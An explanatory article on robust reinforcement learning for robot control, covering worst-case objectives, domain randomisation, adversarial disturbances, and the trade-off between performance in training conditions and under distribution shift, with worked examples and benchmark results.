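# Scoring robust reinforcement learning: in-distribution performance, performance under distribution shift, and the weight between them

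## Training conditions, shifted conditions and robust reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Robot builders usually train policies in a simulator, where practice is faster, cheaper and safer than on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives these reasons for using a simulator to teach a four-legged robot to trot and gallop. No simulator matches the machine exactly, and conditions change as parts wear, loads vary and floors get wet. Robust reinforcement learning methods aim to keep performance high when conditions differ from those in training. These methods sometimes lower performance in the original conditions, so comparing them means weighing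 each method's performance in training conditions against its performance in changed ones.

Suppose two policies for a two-legged robot learn to walk in a simulator. Policy A trains only with a torso of standard mass, while policy B trains with a torso whose mass varies between episodes. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is an expert's walk, A scores 90 at the standard mass and B scores 84. Engineers then add a battery pack that makes the torso 50% heavier, and A's score falls to 40 while B's falls to 70. A is better at the standard mass and B is better at the higher mass, so which training method is better depends on how much each result should count.

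Those numbers are invented, but the ranking of two methods can reverse in measured results too. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, simulated a drone carrying a load on a cable and measured how far the load strayed from its intended path. With light loads on short cables, the error was 7.5 cm for PPO, a standard algorithm, and 9.1 cm for EPOpt, a robust method that concentrates on the worst simulated episodes. With a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances, the error was 18.2 cm for PPO and 13.9 cm for EPOpt. These errors exclude flights that crashed (40 per cent for PPO and 16 per cent for EPOpt in the harder conditions), so they understate EPOpt's lead there.

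The evidence that methods change rank under distribution shift is weaker for legged robots. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano et al., 2025) compares its robust method with a non-robust one, PolyGRAD, on a simulated one-legged hopper. At standard physics, PolyGRAD's return was slightly higher (3,347 versus 3,280), but the difference was within the margin of error. PolyGRAD fell behind when the physics changed.

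Standard policies sometimes still work when a robot carries extra weight. In the simulations of *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020), a four-legged robot could carry up to twice its body mass while pacing, under policies trained without varying the physics. In *CLF-RL* (2025), however, a walking humanoid under the baseline policy drifted off course and hit a table when it carried the heavier test mass.

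### The decision process and the return

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, builds it from five parts:

- a set of states, which for a walking robot would be the positions and speeds of its body and joints;
- a set of actions, here the commands to the motors;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
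- rewards r(s, a, s′) for each such step;
- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. The rewards encode what the designer wants. Tan and colleagues, for example, rewarded distance covered in the desired direction and subtracted a penalty for energy use.

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. It could also depend on the full history, but this brings no advantage when the process is known, because at least one policy that picks a single fixed action in each state is optimal from every starting state (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

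The return is the total reward that a policy collects in an episode. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives the expected return

J(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Benchmarks often report the plain sum over an episode of limited length instead.

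The expected return depends on both π and P. A heavier torso changes P but not π, so the same policy has a different expected return.

### Nominal, in-distribution and shifted conditions

The nominal environment, P₀, is the reference environment from which shifts are measured, usually the simulator with its default settings. In a typical setup, Kim and Sreenath multiplied the mass of Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. The factor 1.0 is nominal, factors from 0.8 to 1.2 count as in-distribution, and the rest count as shifted. Other shifts affect sensors, motor commands or timing instead of the robot's body.

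Training can use the nominal environment alone or a distribution of environments. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) compared the two in *EPOpt*, using a simulated hopper. They trained three policies at a single torso mass each (3, 6 and 9), and a fourth on masses repeatedly sampled from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. A torso mass of 7 is therefore a shifted condition for the policy trained at 6 but is within the training conditions of the fourth policy.

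Methods in the same comparison often train in different conditions. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, tested five methods on a simulated humanoid. Two trained on the nominal robot, and the other three trained inside a randomised range of conditions. The benchmark's range for the mass of the robot's links is 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal. A factor of 1.2 is inside that range but is new to a policy trained only on the nominal robot. A factor of 1.5, which the benchmark also tested, is a shift for all five methods. If each method's own training distribution defined "in-distribution", the methods would be scored under different conditions. A fair comparison therefore uses one set of reference training conditions for every method, even if some methods also trained in others.

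### The standard objective and the robust objective

A standard method looks for the policy with the highest expected return in the nominal environment:

maximise over π: J(π, P₀).

The robust objective replaces the single environment with an uncertainty set U, the set of environments against which a method is trained or judged. It looks for the policy whose lowest expected return over that set is as high as possible:

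maximise over π: the minimum over P in U of J(π, P).

That minimum is the policy's worst-case score. If U contains only P₀, the two objectives coincide.

Grand-Clément gives a small example that can be solved by hand. From a starting state, the agent picks one of two actions, lands in a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0, and returns to the start. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p, and action 2 with probability 1 − p. If p = 0 in the nominal environment, the optimal policy under the standard objective always picks action 2 and earns a reward of 1 every round. That policy earns nothing if p is actually 1.

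Now let U contain every p from 0 to 1. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability reaches the good state half of the time, whatever p is. No policy can guarantee more, because at p = ½ both actions succeed half of the time. The policy that maximizes the robust objective therefore succeeds only half of the time in the nominal environment, where another policy would always succeed.

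The shape of U matters as much as its size. U may be a range of physical values, such as torso masses up to 20 per cent from nominal, or a set of transition probabilities close to the nominal ones. Kim and Sreenath allow any transition probabilities whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal ones, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, stays below a limit ε. They apply the limit separately to each state-action pair, a property known as rectangularity, so the worst case may combine one kind of unfavourable change in one state with a different kind in the next. A range of masses is milder in this respect because a robot with a heavy torso keeps it for the whole episode.

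Some objectives lie between the nominal case and the strict minimum, such as the average return over a distribution of environments. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out that returns can differ widely between environments even when the average is good, and they maximise the average over only the worst fraction of cases. Each round of their algorithm simulates a batch of episodes and updates the policy on only those with the lowest returns, such as the bottom tenth. Using the whole batch gives the ordinary average, and shrinking the fraction moves the objective towards the strict minimum.

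### Ways to train for robustness

**Domain randomisation** changes the simulator but not the learning rule. At the start of each episode, the trainer draws physical parameters such as mass, friction or motor strength from chosen ranges and keeps them fixed until the episode ends. Chen and colleagues, for instance, draw gravity, body morphology and actuator gearing for their simulated walkers from 0.9 to 1.1 times the nominal values. The designer's main decision is which ranges to use, and *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that the method's effectiveness depends on them.

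**Adversarial training** replaces random variation with a second learner, the adversary, which earns reward when the policy does badly. The two usually update in turns, so the disturbances track the policy's current weaknesses. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017), usually abbreviated RARL, uses an adversary that applies external forces to the robot's body. Other adversaries alter the commands sent to the motors, or alter the sensor readings without changing the physics. Limiting the adversary's strength keeps the task achievable for the policy. In the RobustRLlib version of RARL, for example, the adversary can apply at most 5 newtons to the feet of the two-legged walker.

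**Worst-case value updates** put the pessimism into the arithmetic of learning. Many algorithms estimate a value V(s) for each state, the return they expect from there on. The ordinary update adds the immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state. The robust update uses the lowest such average that any environment in the uncertainty set could produce:

V(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of E_p[V(s′)] ].

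Here the outer average runs over the policy's actions, and U(s, a) holds the transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. Searching all of them directly would be hopeless in most problems. For the Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood, Kim and Sreenath use an identity that reduces the search to a single number η:

min over p of E_p[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E₀[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η },

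where E₀ is the average under the nominal probabilities. The exponential gives extra weight to next states with low values, and a larger η gives them more. The learner can therefore sample from the nominal simulator and still train as if the outcomes had been worse.

**Smoothing** penalises the policy for reacting very differently to nearly identical observations. One variant in RobustRLlib searches a small neighbourhood of each state for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, and penalises the size of that change. Another also keeps the estimated values nearly constant across the neighbourhood. The penalties are mainly meant for noisy or falsified sensor readings and leave the training physics unchanged, so a smoothed policy might not cope with a heavier torso.

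Published methods often combine these techniques. Kim and Sreenath's method uses both the robust value update and a set of varied simulators, and gives more weight to the simulators in which the current policy does worst.

### Two scores and a weight

A comparison of policies can start from two scores, however the policies were trained. The in-distribution score, I, is a policy's average normalised return in the reference training conditions. The shifted score, S, is its normalised return in test conditions that differ from them. Normalising puts I and S on a common scale.

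S summarizes many tests in one number, which may be their average or their minimum. The choice can change which method scores higher. In *RRLS*, a benchmark for robust methods (Zouitine et al., 2024), RARL had better worst-case returns than TD3, a standard method, but a lower average return in most of the environments. Any report of S should therefore state which summary it uses.

The weight, w, is the share from 0 to 1 that the shifted score has in the total. A method's weighted score is

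W(w) = (1 − w)I + wS.

The weighted score counts only the reference conditions at w = 0 and only the shifted ones at w = 1. For the walking robot, with a single shifted test, policy A scores 85.0 and policy B scores 82.6 at w = 0.1. At w = 0.5, policy A scores 65 and policy B scores 77, so B overtakes A somewhere between those two weights.

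## Why robust training can lower performance on the training distribution

A standard method looks for the policy with the highest expected return on the training distribution. If it finds that policy, a robust method can at best match its score there. The robust method scores lower when protecting against changed conditions requires behaviour that is suboptimal on the training distribution.

### The two-route example

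A delivery robot can take a short route or a long one. The short route pays 10 in normal conditions and −10 when the ground is slippery, while the long route pays 6 in both. Normal ground is the reference condition and slippery ground is the shift. The robot cannot tell them apart before it sets off, so all a policy can decide is the probability q of taking the short route. Its scores are

I = 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q

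S = −10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 16q.

Every point added to I takes four points from S. A standard method sets q = 1 and scores I = 10 and S = −10. A robust method maximises the lower of the two returns, which is 6 − 16q, so it sets q = 0 and scores 6 in both conditions. It scores four points less than the standard method on normal ground, even though each method has found the exact optimum of its own objective.

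Domain randomisation can lead to either answer, depending on the share p of training episodes that take place on slippery ground. The average return is 6 + 4q(1 − 5p), so the best policy always takes the short route when p is below 0.2 and always takes the long one when p is above 0.2. Randomising with 10 per cent slippery episodes would therefore change nothing, while 30 per cent would lower I by 4 points and raise S by 16. A designer who gradually widens the training range may see no effect at first and then a sudden one.

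### Letting the policy find out which condition holds

The conflict depends on the robot having to choose a route without knowing whether the ground is slippery. If it could test the ground first, for a reward penalty of 1, it would take the short route on normal ground, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9, and the long route on slippery ground, for 6 − 1 = 5.

| Policy | I | S |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short route | 10 | −10 |
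| Short route half of the time | 8 | −2 |
| Always the long route | 6 | 6 |
| Test, then choose | 9 | 5 |

Without the test, a policy needs q = 0.75 to reach I = 9, and its S is then −6. Testing raises S by 11 points at the same I. The conflict remains, because the testing policy still scores one point less than the short route on normal ground and one point less than the long route on slippery ground. A robust method with a strict worst-case objective would still select the long route, because its lowest return is 6 and the testing policy's is 5. That choice loses three points on normal ground to gain one on slippery ground.

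How much the test helps depends on its penalty and its accuracy. If the test is always correct and carries a penalty of c, the scores are 10 − c and 6 − c. With no penalty, the two scores do not conflict. With a penalty above 3.2, some random mixture of the two routes beats testing on both scores. If the penalty is 1 but the test is correct only 90 per cent of the time, the scores fall from 9 and 5 to 8.6 and 3.4.

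A walking robot can run a similar test without stopping, since its first few steps reveal something about the load it carries. The policy then needs a memory of recent observations, and it may lose reward until it has worked out the conditions. Memory can help here because the process is unknown, whereas a policy gains nothing from remembering the past when the process is known.

Testing the conditions helps only if they last. Kim and Sreenath note that under rectangular uncertainty, where the worst case may differ from one state and action to the next, a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Past observations don't help predict an environment that can change to the robot's disadvantage at every step. Training on a rectangular set therefore doesn't reward a policy for learning to test its conditions, even if the real shift is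 a battery pack that stays on the robot all day.

### Environments that need different actions

The kind of hedging the two routes require also occurs in standard test problems. In the gambler's problem, a player bets on coin flips until the balance reaches $100 or runs out. Panaganti and Kalathil (2022), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, trained policies with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time and tested them with coins that land heads less often. The non-robust policy's success rate dropped drastically as heads became less likely, and the robust policy did consistently better.

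No fixed way of betting is best for both coins. A player who wants to turn $50 into $100 can stake it all on one flip or bet $1 at a time. With the 60 per cent coin, the single flip succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while small bets succeed almost always because the player's advantage builds up over many flips. With a 45 per cent coin, the single flip succeeds 45 per cent of the time, while small bets succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. Choosing the single flip to protect against the bad coin therefore lowers the success rate with the good one by about 40 percentage points.

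*Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) reports that robust training lowered performance near the training conditions in a small grid world. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and the goal is in the lower-right, with four cliff cells between them. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping off the cliff and −0.01 for every other step. With probability p, the agent makes one of the three moves it did not choose. Training used p = 0.10, and the uncertainty set allowed values up to about 0.195. The robust learner learned a policy that keeps away from the cliff. The standard learner did better when p was close to 0.10, while the robust learner came closer to the best achievable robust policy over the rest of the range. These values were calculated exactly instead of averaged over test episodes, so sampling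 noise in testing cannot explain the difference.

Longer training and larger networks do not remove this drop in performance, because it comes from the robust objective itself. In a plot of return against the size of the shift, the curves for standard and robust training cross, and the two policies behave in visibly different ways.

### Uncertainty sets larger than the real shifts

A robust method may also protect against changes that never happen. Suppose the two-route robot trains against ice, where the short route scores −10, but the worst condition it ever meets is damp ground, where the short route scores 8. The robust policy takes the long route and scores 6 on both the training distribution and damp ground. The standard policy scores 10 and 8, so robust training has lowered both scores.

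The loss in nominal reward need not grow smoothly with the size of the uncertainty set. In Grand-Clément's two-action example, where the actions succeed with probabilities p and 1 − p, guarding against every p from 0 to 1 loses half of the nominal reward. If p can only reach 0.4, the second action succeeds at least 60 per cent of the time, so always choosing it is optimal under both objectives and the robust policy loses nothing. The loss stays at zero until the upper limit on p reaches one half, then jumps to half of the nominal reward.

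Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme case in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Their grid world has a goal worth 1 and several dangerous cells that end the episode with a reward of −1. When the set of possible disturbances to the agent's movement is rather large, the robust solution avoids the path to the goal altogether, because the worst case near the dangerous cells makes staying away the better choice.

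Rectangular sets add to the problem because they can make the task extremely hard or even impossible, as Schott and colleagues observe. Some methods instead fix the physical parameters for a whole episode or limit how fast they can change. This usually keeps the task solvable, but a disturbance fixed for the episode may not expose weaknesses that only a well-timed one would reveal.

A set can also be larger than its designer intended. A simple way to approximate the worst case is to simulate m next states and use the lowest value among them. Kim and Sreenath point out that this puts all the probability on one sample, which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of log m from the uniform distribution over the samples. With ten samples the divergence is about 2.3, so a designer who had planned a limit of 0.1 would be training against a far larger set. Kim and Sreenath's exponential weighting avoids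 this problem.

When the uncertainty set is too large, the robust method scores lower than the standard one both in the reference conditions and under the shifts that actually occur. It scores higher only under more extreme shifts, if at all. Retraining with a smaller set should then raise both scores.

### Attacks that destroy the training signal

Adversarial training can also fail by making the task so hard that the policy stops learning. Schott and colleagues illustrate this with a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can lose most of its sensor information for a moment and still recover, but if an attack blinds it completely on the bridge, it cannot cross, however long it trains. Such an attack is useful when there is a safe detour, because the agent learns to take the detour. If the bridge is the only way, the agent never reaches the reward and so gets no feedback to learn from.

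A policy that fails to learn because its adversary is too strong scores badly everywhere, including under the attacks it trained against. With an oversized uncertainty set, by contrast, the policy still performs well in the worst environments of the set. The learning curve may also collapse as the adversary gets stronger, in which case weakening the adversary should improve every score. Published remedies include penalising the adversary for large disturbances and tying its strength to the policy's progress.

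### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues limit the attack by how much return it leaves within reach, separately for each state and action. The definition uses three quantities, all of them returns the agent can expect after taking action a in state s:

- Q₀(s, a), the best expected return without an attack;
- Q_worst(s, a), the best expected return against the strongest attack in the uncertainty set;
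- Q_ξ(s, a), the best expected return against a particular attack ξ.

The attack ξ is α-reward-preserving at that state and action if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q₀(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Here α is the share of the gap between the unattacked and worst-case returns that must stay achievable. If the unattacked return is 100 and the worst-case return is 20, an attack with α = 0.6 must leave a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 achievable. At α = 1 the attack may not lower the achievable return, and at α = 0 it may use the whole uncertainty set. The return only has to be achievable by a policy that has adapted to the attack, so the current policy may do much worse than 68. The permitted attack is weak on the bridge, where a small disturbance already destroys most of the return, and can be much stronger in open terrain.

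α also acts as a weight inside training. Schott and colleagues show that the attack reverses the agent's preference between two actions roughly when the worst-case gain from switching exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. Switching from the short route to the long one loses 4 and gains 16, so the agent switches when α is below 0.8. The rule is exact only if the attack pushes the value of both actions equally close to the floor that α sets.

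Nobody can compute the best possible returns in a large problem, so Schott and colleagues replace the ideal policy with a slightly older copy of the policy being trained. A neural network estimates that copy's return under attacks of different sizes. At each step, the algorithm finds the largest attack whose estimated return stays above the floor. It then draws the actual size at random, with 99 per cent of draws below that limit.

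The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with attacks on the sensor readings only. A policy trained for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million steps with them. The comparison included policies trained with a single attack size and policies trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random. Each setting had three training runs.

The policies trained with one fixed attack size did well at that size, but their robustness carried over poorly to much smaller or larger attacks. This is probably because a policy under constant attack learns to correct for readings that are always off by a certain amount, and the correction causes errors when the readings are accurate. A fixed attack size also doesn't vary with the terrain, so the same attack can be too strong on the bridge and too weak in the open.

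Varying the perturbation size at random gave good returns over a wider range. In the main comparison, the reward-preserving policy with α = 0.6 had a higher return than the randomly attacked policies, both with no perturbation and at every perturbation size tested. In further tests with other kinds of attack, specialist policies sometimes beat it slightly at particular sizes, but they did worse with no perturbation or under stronger attacks. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well across the range.

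These results show that a better choice of attack can reduce how much adversarial training lowers performance on the training distribution. They are weaker evidence that the loss disappears, because the other policies in the comparison had also trained under attack. A comparison with the original policy would not resolve this either, since the policies trained under attack had 30 million extra steps of training. Schott and colleagues left attacks on the physics, such as making the torso heavier or the floor slippery, for future work.

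### Limited capacity and training data

A robust policy has more to learn, because one network may have to represent good behaviour for many different robot bodies and floor surfaces. A network large enough for one combination may be too small for all of them. The same amount of training experience must also cover more conditions, and some methods discard part of it. EPOpt, for example, discards nine in ten episodes when it trains on the worst tenth.

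Panaganti and Kalathil proved an upper bound on the number of samples robust training needs when the learner can sample the nominal simulator at any state and action. For uncertainty sets based on total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions), their bound is larger than the best one for standard training by a factor of about the number of states divided by 1 − γ. With 100 states and γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000. They could not say whether robust training needs that many samples or whether a better proof would lower the bound.

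Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, have since found matching upper and lower bounds for a related problem, where the goal is a high average reward per step. The bounds depend on the size σ of the uncertainty set and on H₀ and H_σ. H₀ measures how much the starting state can affect the total reward under optimal behaviour in the nominal environment, and it is large when bad situations take a long time to escape. H_σ is the corresponding number for the robust problem.

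For a given accuracy, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the standard problem needs a number of samples proportional to H₀. At high accuracy, the robust problem needs a number proportional to min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ². If H₀ and H_σ are both 100 and σ is 0.1, the robust problem needs about eleven times as many samples as the standard one. If H_σ is only 5, it needs less than a tenth as many. Yang and colleagues prove that any combination of H₀ and H_σ can occur, so robust learning doesn't always need more samples.

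When a shortage of data or capacity causes the gap in performance on the training distribution, more training or a larger network narrows it. Repeated training runs may also give widely different results. If a comparison stops all methods after the same number of steps, a method that is only slower to learn can appear to have permanently lower performance.

### Cues that work only in training

Some information is reliable only in the reference conditions. A policy that uses it scores higher there, but a robust method may teach the policy to ignore it.

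Suppose the two-route robot has a sensor that reads 0.50 on normal ground and 0.60 on slippery ground. A policy that relies on the sensor takes the right route each time, scoring 10 on normal ground and 6 on slippery ground. If an adversary can move the reading by up to 0.1, slippery ground can also read 0.50, so a policy that must guarantee a return of 6 has to take the long route at that reading. It then takes the long route on normal ground even when no adversary is present, and its I falls from 10 to 6. If the adversary can move the reading by only 0.04, the readings for the two kinds of ground don't overlap, so the policy can take the short route whenever the reading is below 0.55 and still score 10 and 6.

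Training a policy to respond similarly to similar observations can also lower performance on the training distribution, even without an adversary, because the best action sometimes depends on a small difference between observations.

Researchers can identify this cause by hiding or scrambling the suspected cue and measuring the standard policy again in otherwise unchanged conditions. If its score drops to about the robust policy's level, the cue probably accounts for the difference.

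### How large the cost can be

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worst-case reward a policy must give up to be optimal in the nominal environment. Let ρ* be the highest average reward per step in that environment. At least one policy that achieves ρ* there has a worst-case average reward of at least ρ* − σH₀. No policy can have a worst-case average reward above ρ*, so this policy's worst-case reward is at most σH₀ below that of the best robust policy.

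In each step, the worst environment can shift at most a share σ of the probability from good next states to bad ones. Moving from the best state to the worst lowers future reward by at most H₀, so the expected loss per step is at most σH₀.

The same limit, σH₀, applies to the reward that the best robust policy loses in the nominal environment. That environment belongs to the uncertainty set, so the policy's reward there is at least its worst-case reward, which is at least ρ* − σH₀. When rewards run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.01 and H₀ = 20, neither this loss nor the gain from robustness can exceed 0.2 per step. With σ = 0.1 the limit is 2, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

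The result assumes finitely many states and actions, a long-run average reward, and a rectangular set of environments based on total variation. It also assumes that under every policy and every environment in the set, the process settles into a single group of recurring states, so the starting point does not affect the long-run average. A robot that can break beyond repair violates this condition if a working robot can also run indefinitely. The limit applies to exact optima. If several policies are optimal in the nominal environment, it covers at least one of them but may not cover the one that training finds.

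Panaganti and Kalathil construct an example in which the loss from ignoring robustness becomes very large as the discount factor γ approaches 1. An agent starts in state 0. Moving left gives a return of 0. Moving right gives a reward of −100γ/99 and takes the agent to state 1, where each further move right gives a reward of 1. In the nominal environment, the agent stays in state 1 and keeps collecting that reward. In the only other environment in the set, moving right from state 1 sends the agent back to state 0, where it must take the negative reward again to return to state 1.

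The policy that is optimal in the nominal environment always moves right. In the other environment, its discounted return is −γ/(99(1 − γ²)), while the robust policy moves left at the start and gets 0 in both environments. As γ approaches 1, the gap between the two policies' returns in the other environment grows without limit, at the same rate as the largest return possible with rewards of this size. Panaganti and Kalathil conclude that, in this sense, a non-robust policy can be as bad in the worst case as an arbitrary one.

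In this example, at γ = 0.99, the nominal optimum earns 98 in the nominal environment and about −0.50 in the other. The robust policy earns 98 points less in the nominal environment and about half a point more in the other. At γ = 0.999, it earns about 998 less and about 5 more. The example shows how the worst-case loss grows with γ, but few designers would choose the robust policy here.

It also relies on special assumptions. The set has just two environments, which send the agent to different states with certainty, the largest possible difference in total variation. Moving right from state 0 gives a negative reward, although the paper's general setting assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

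### When robustness costs nothing

If one policy is optimal in every environment of the uncertainty set, it is optimal under both objectives. A shift can lower every policy's return without changing which action is best. If the short route returned 7 on slippery ground instead of −10, it would be the better route in both conditions, and the objectives would no longer conflict.

In a second experiment, on the Pendulum task, Mandal and colleagues found little sign that robust training lowered performance on the training distribution. The agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there by applying one of two opposite torques or none. A faulty motor reverses each nonzero torque with probability p. Training used a fault rate of 0.10, and the uncertainty set covered rates from 0 to 0.25. The set was defined by a limit on the chi-square divergence from the nominal probabilities, which is the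 sum of the squared change in each probability divided by its nominal value.

Mandal and colleagues kept the methods closely comparable. For each random seed, they trained a standard policy for 150,000 steps, then continued training one copy with the standard method and two others with versions of the robust method. All three copies collected the same amount of new data and made the same number of updates to their action-value estimates. The final comparison used ten seeds and 100 test episodes per policy, with the same starting positions and motor faults for each method.

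At fault rates of 0 and 0.05, the robust and standard policies had similar returns. From the training rate of 0.10 upwards, the robust policies had a growing advantage. At 0.25, one version led the standard policy by about 129 return points over a 200-step episode, with a 95 per cent interval from 95 to 164, and the other led by about 125. Because the policies were trained at a fault rate of 0.10, the test without faults is also a mild shift. Robust training showed no loss at the training rate here, but it did show a loss in the same study's cliff experiment, so the result depends on the task as well as the method.

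Robust training can also raise I. It cannot beat the optimum of the standard objective, but standard training often stops short of that optimum. Varied conditions may keep a policy from settling on a fragile solution that happens to work early in training. Value-based learners choose the action with the highest estimated value, which favours actions whose values they have overestimated, and pessimistic updates may offset this common error. In both cases, robust training acts as a regulariser, a restriction that helps the learner find a better solution. The Pendulum results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. When a robust method scores higher in the reference conditions, it is also worth checking whether the standard method had enough training and tuning.

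*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li et al., 2024) proves that a policy can be robust to attacks on observations without losing performance on the training distribution. The proof assumes that small changes to an observation do not change which action is optimal (the consistency assumption). An ordinary optimal policy that sees a falsified observation then still picks an action that is optimal for the true state. Since the attack has no effect on its return and no policy could do better, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

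The argument depends on the consistency assumption. For the two-route robot, the assumption holds when the adversary can move the sensor reading by 0.04, but fails at 0.1, where the same reading can come from situations that need different routes. In general, it fails near any border between situations that need different actions. How much this matters depends on how often the policy comes near such borders and how harmful a wrong action is there. The argument also assumes that the physics stays the same, so it doesn't apply to changes such as a heavier torso.

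Even where the assumption holds, a trained policy may be vulnerable because it only approximates the optimum. Li and colleagues argue that training should reduce the largest error in the value estimates (the "infinity-error" of their title), not just the average error, because estimates that are accurate on average can still have a few large errors that an attacker can find.

Schott and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal without attacks remains optimal under the worst reward-preserving attack if the uncertainty set is so large that the strongest attack reduces every action in every state to the same minimum value. In that case, the worst reward-preserving attack has the same effect as multiplying all rewards by α and adding a constant, which leaves the order of the actions unchanged. The agent can still learn to recover from disturbances along its usual path, but it has no incentive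 to choose a safer one. When the set is small enough that some actions have better worst cases than others, the agent does have that incentive, and robust training can lower performance on the training distribution.

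## Choosing the test conditions and the scale of the scores

The loss and the gain from robust training are differences between scores, so both depend on the test conditions and the scale. An evaluator who chooses these after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one method. The easiest order is to choose the reference conditions first, then the shifts, then a way to summarise many shifted tests, and finally the scale.

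### One reference distribution for all methods

The reference conditions for a walking robot could be a torso of exactly standard mass, or masses drawn evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 times standard. The single mass is easier to reproduce, but it is also the only mass at which a standard method has trained. The range is the better choice if the robots in use vary that much. Either way, a report of I should list the parameters, their ranges and the distribution over them.

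Domain randomisation makes it harder to say which tests count as shifted. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues tested simulated walkers with gravity, body morphology and motor gearing at 0.6 to 1.4 times their nominal values, in steps of 0.1. For DR-SAC, the benchmark's domain-randomised method, two of the eight shifted tests of each factor do not go beyond the training conditions, because 0.9 and 1.1 are at the edge of its training range.

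For a simulated humanoid, the same benchmark groups the tests by where they fall relative to a randomised training range. Of 31 conditions, two were nominal, six were inside the range, eighteen were on its boundary and five were beyond it. The performance score used only the five beyond it. In one, contact friction was 0.1, below the training minimum of 0.2. In another, commands took 80 milliseconds to reach the motors, longer than the training maximum of 60.

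Adversarial training raises the same difficulty. ATLA, another method in the benchmark, trains a policy against an adversary that alters its observations. On the hopper, the adversary could change the normalised observations by up to 0.075. A test with smaller changes is a distribution shift for a standard method, but ATLA's training already covers such changes.

Tests inside a method's training range are still legitimate, because randomisation is meant to prepare a method for expected variation. They measure how well it handles changes its designer anticipated, while tests beyond the range measure how well it handles unexpected ones. A clear report labels each test as inside, on the edge of or beyond each method's training range. It also gives S twice, once for all tests and once for those beyond every method's range. If a method leads only when the familiar tests are included, its advantage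 probably comes from having trained on similar conditions.

### Which part of the interaction changes

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, classify shifts by the part of the interaction that changes. They write the probability of one step as a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

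where s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. A shift is a change in at least one of the five mechanisms behind these factors:

- the initial state, such as the robot's starting position or the layout of the room;
- the observation mechanism, such as a noisy sensor or a tilted camera;
- the policy implementation, such as rounding the network's numbers to fit a smaller chip;
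- the transition dynamics, such as a heavier torso or a slippery floor;
- the reward mechanism, such as a larger penalty for energy use.

A distribution shift requires a change in the environment's mechanisms, not just in the data. A policy that improves with training visits different states, but this is not a shift because the mechanisms stay the same. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule are not a shift either, but replacing that rule with random moves would be.

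Papers classify errors in executed actions differently, so evaluators need to state which convention they use. If a motor adds random error to a command, Wibowo and colleagues treat the command as the action, so the error belongs to the dynamics. Chen and colleagues list action shifts separately, and add categories for latency (delays in sensing or acting) and for semantic changes such as a moved goal. The term "visual robustness" is also ambiguous, because it can cover several kinds of shift. In the taxonomy, a new table colour changes the initial state, a moving lamp changes the dynamics, and a moved camera changes the observation mechanism.

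The kind of shift tested matters because it can change which method ranks higher. Wibowo and colleagues re-examined published results for two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on a simulated robotic hand controlled from camera images. In the original scene, PIE-G succeeded in roughly 86 per cent of attempts and SGQN in roughly 89 per cent. PIE-G did better under the hardest colour changes (60 per cent against 32 per cent), but SGQN did better under the hardest changes of camera view (51 per cent against 16 per cent).

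Their own experiment used a 30-by-30 grid world in which an agent looks for a goal among ten obstacles. Three standard algorithms trained for 250 episodes. One mechanism then changed, and training continued for another 150. The table gives mean success rates over five runs, for the last 50 episodes before the change and for all 150 after it.

| Algorithm | Before the change | After obstacles start moving | After the agent's view shifts by one cell |
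|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| A2C | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PPO | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.76 |

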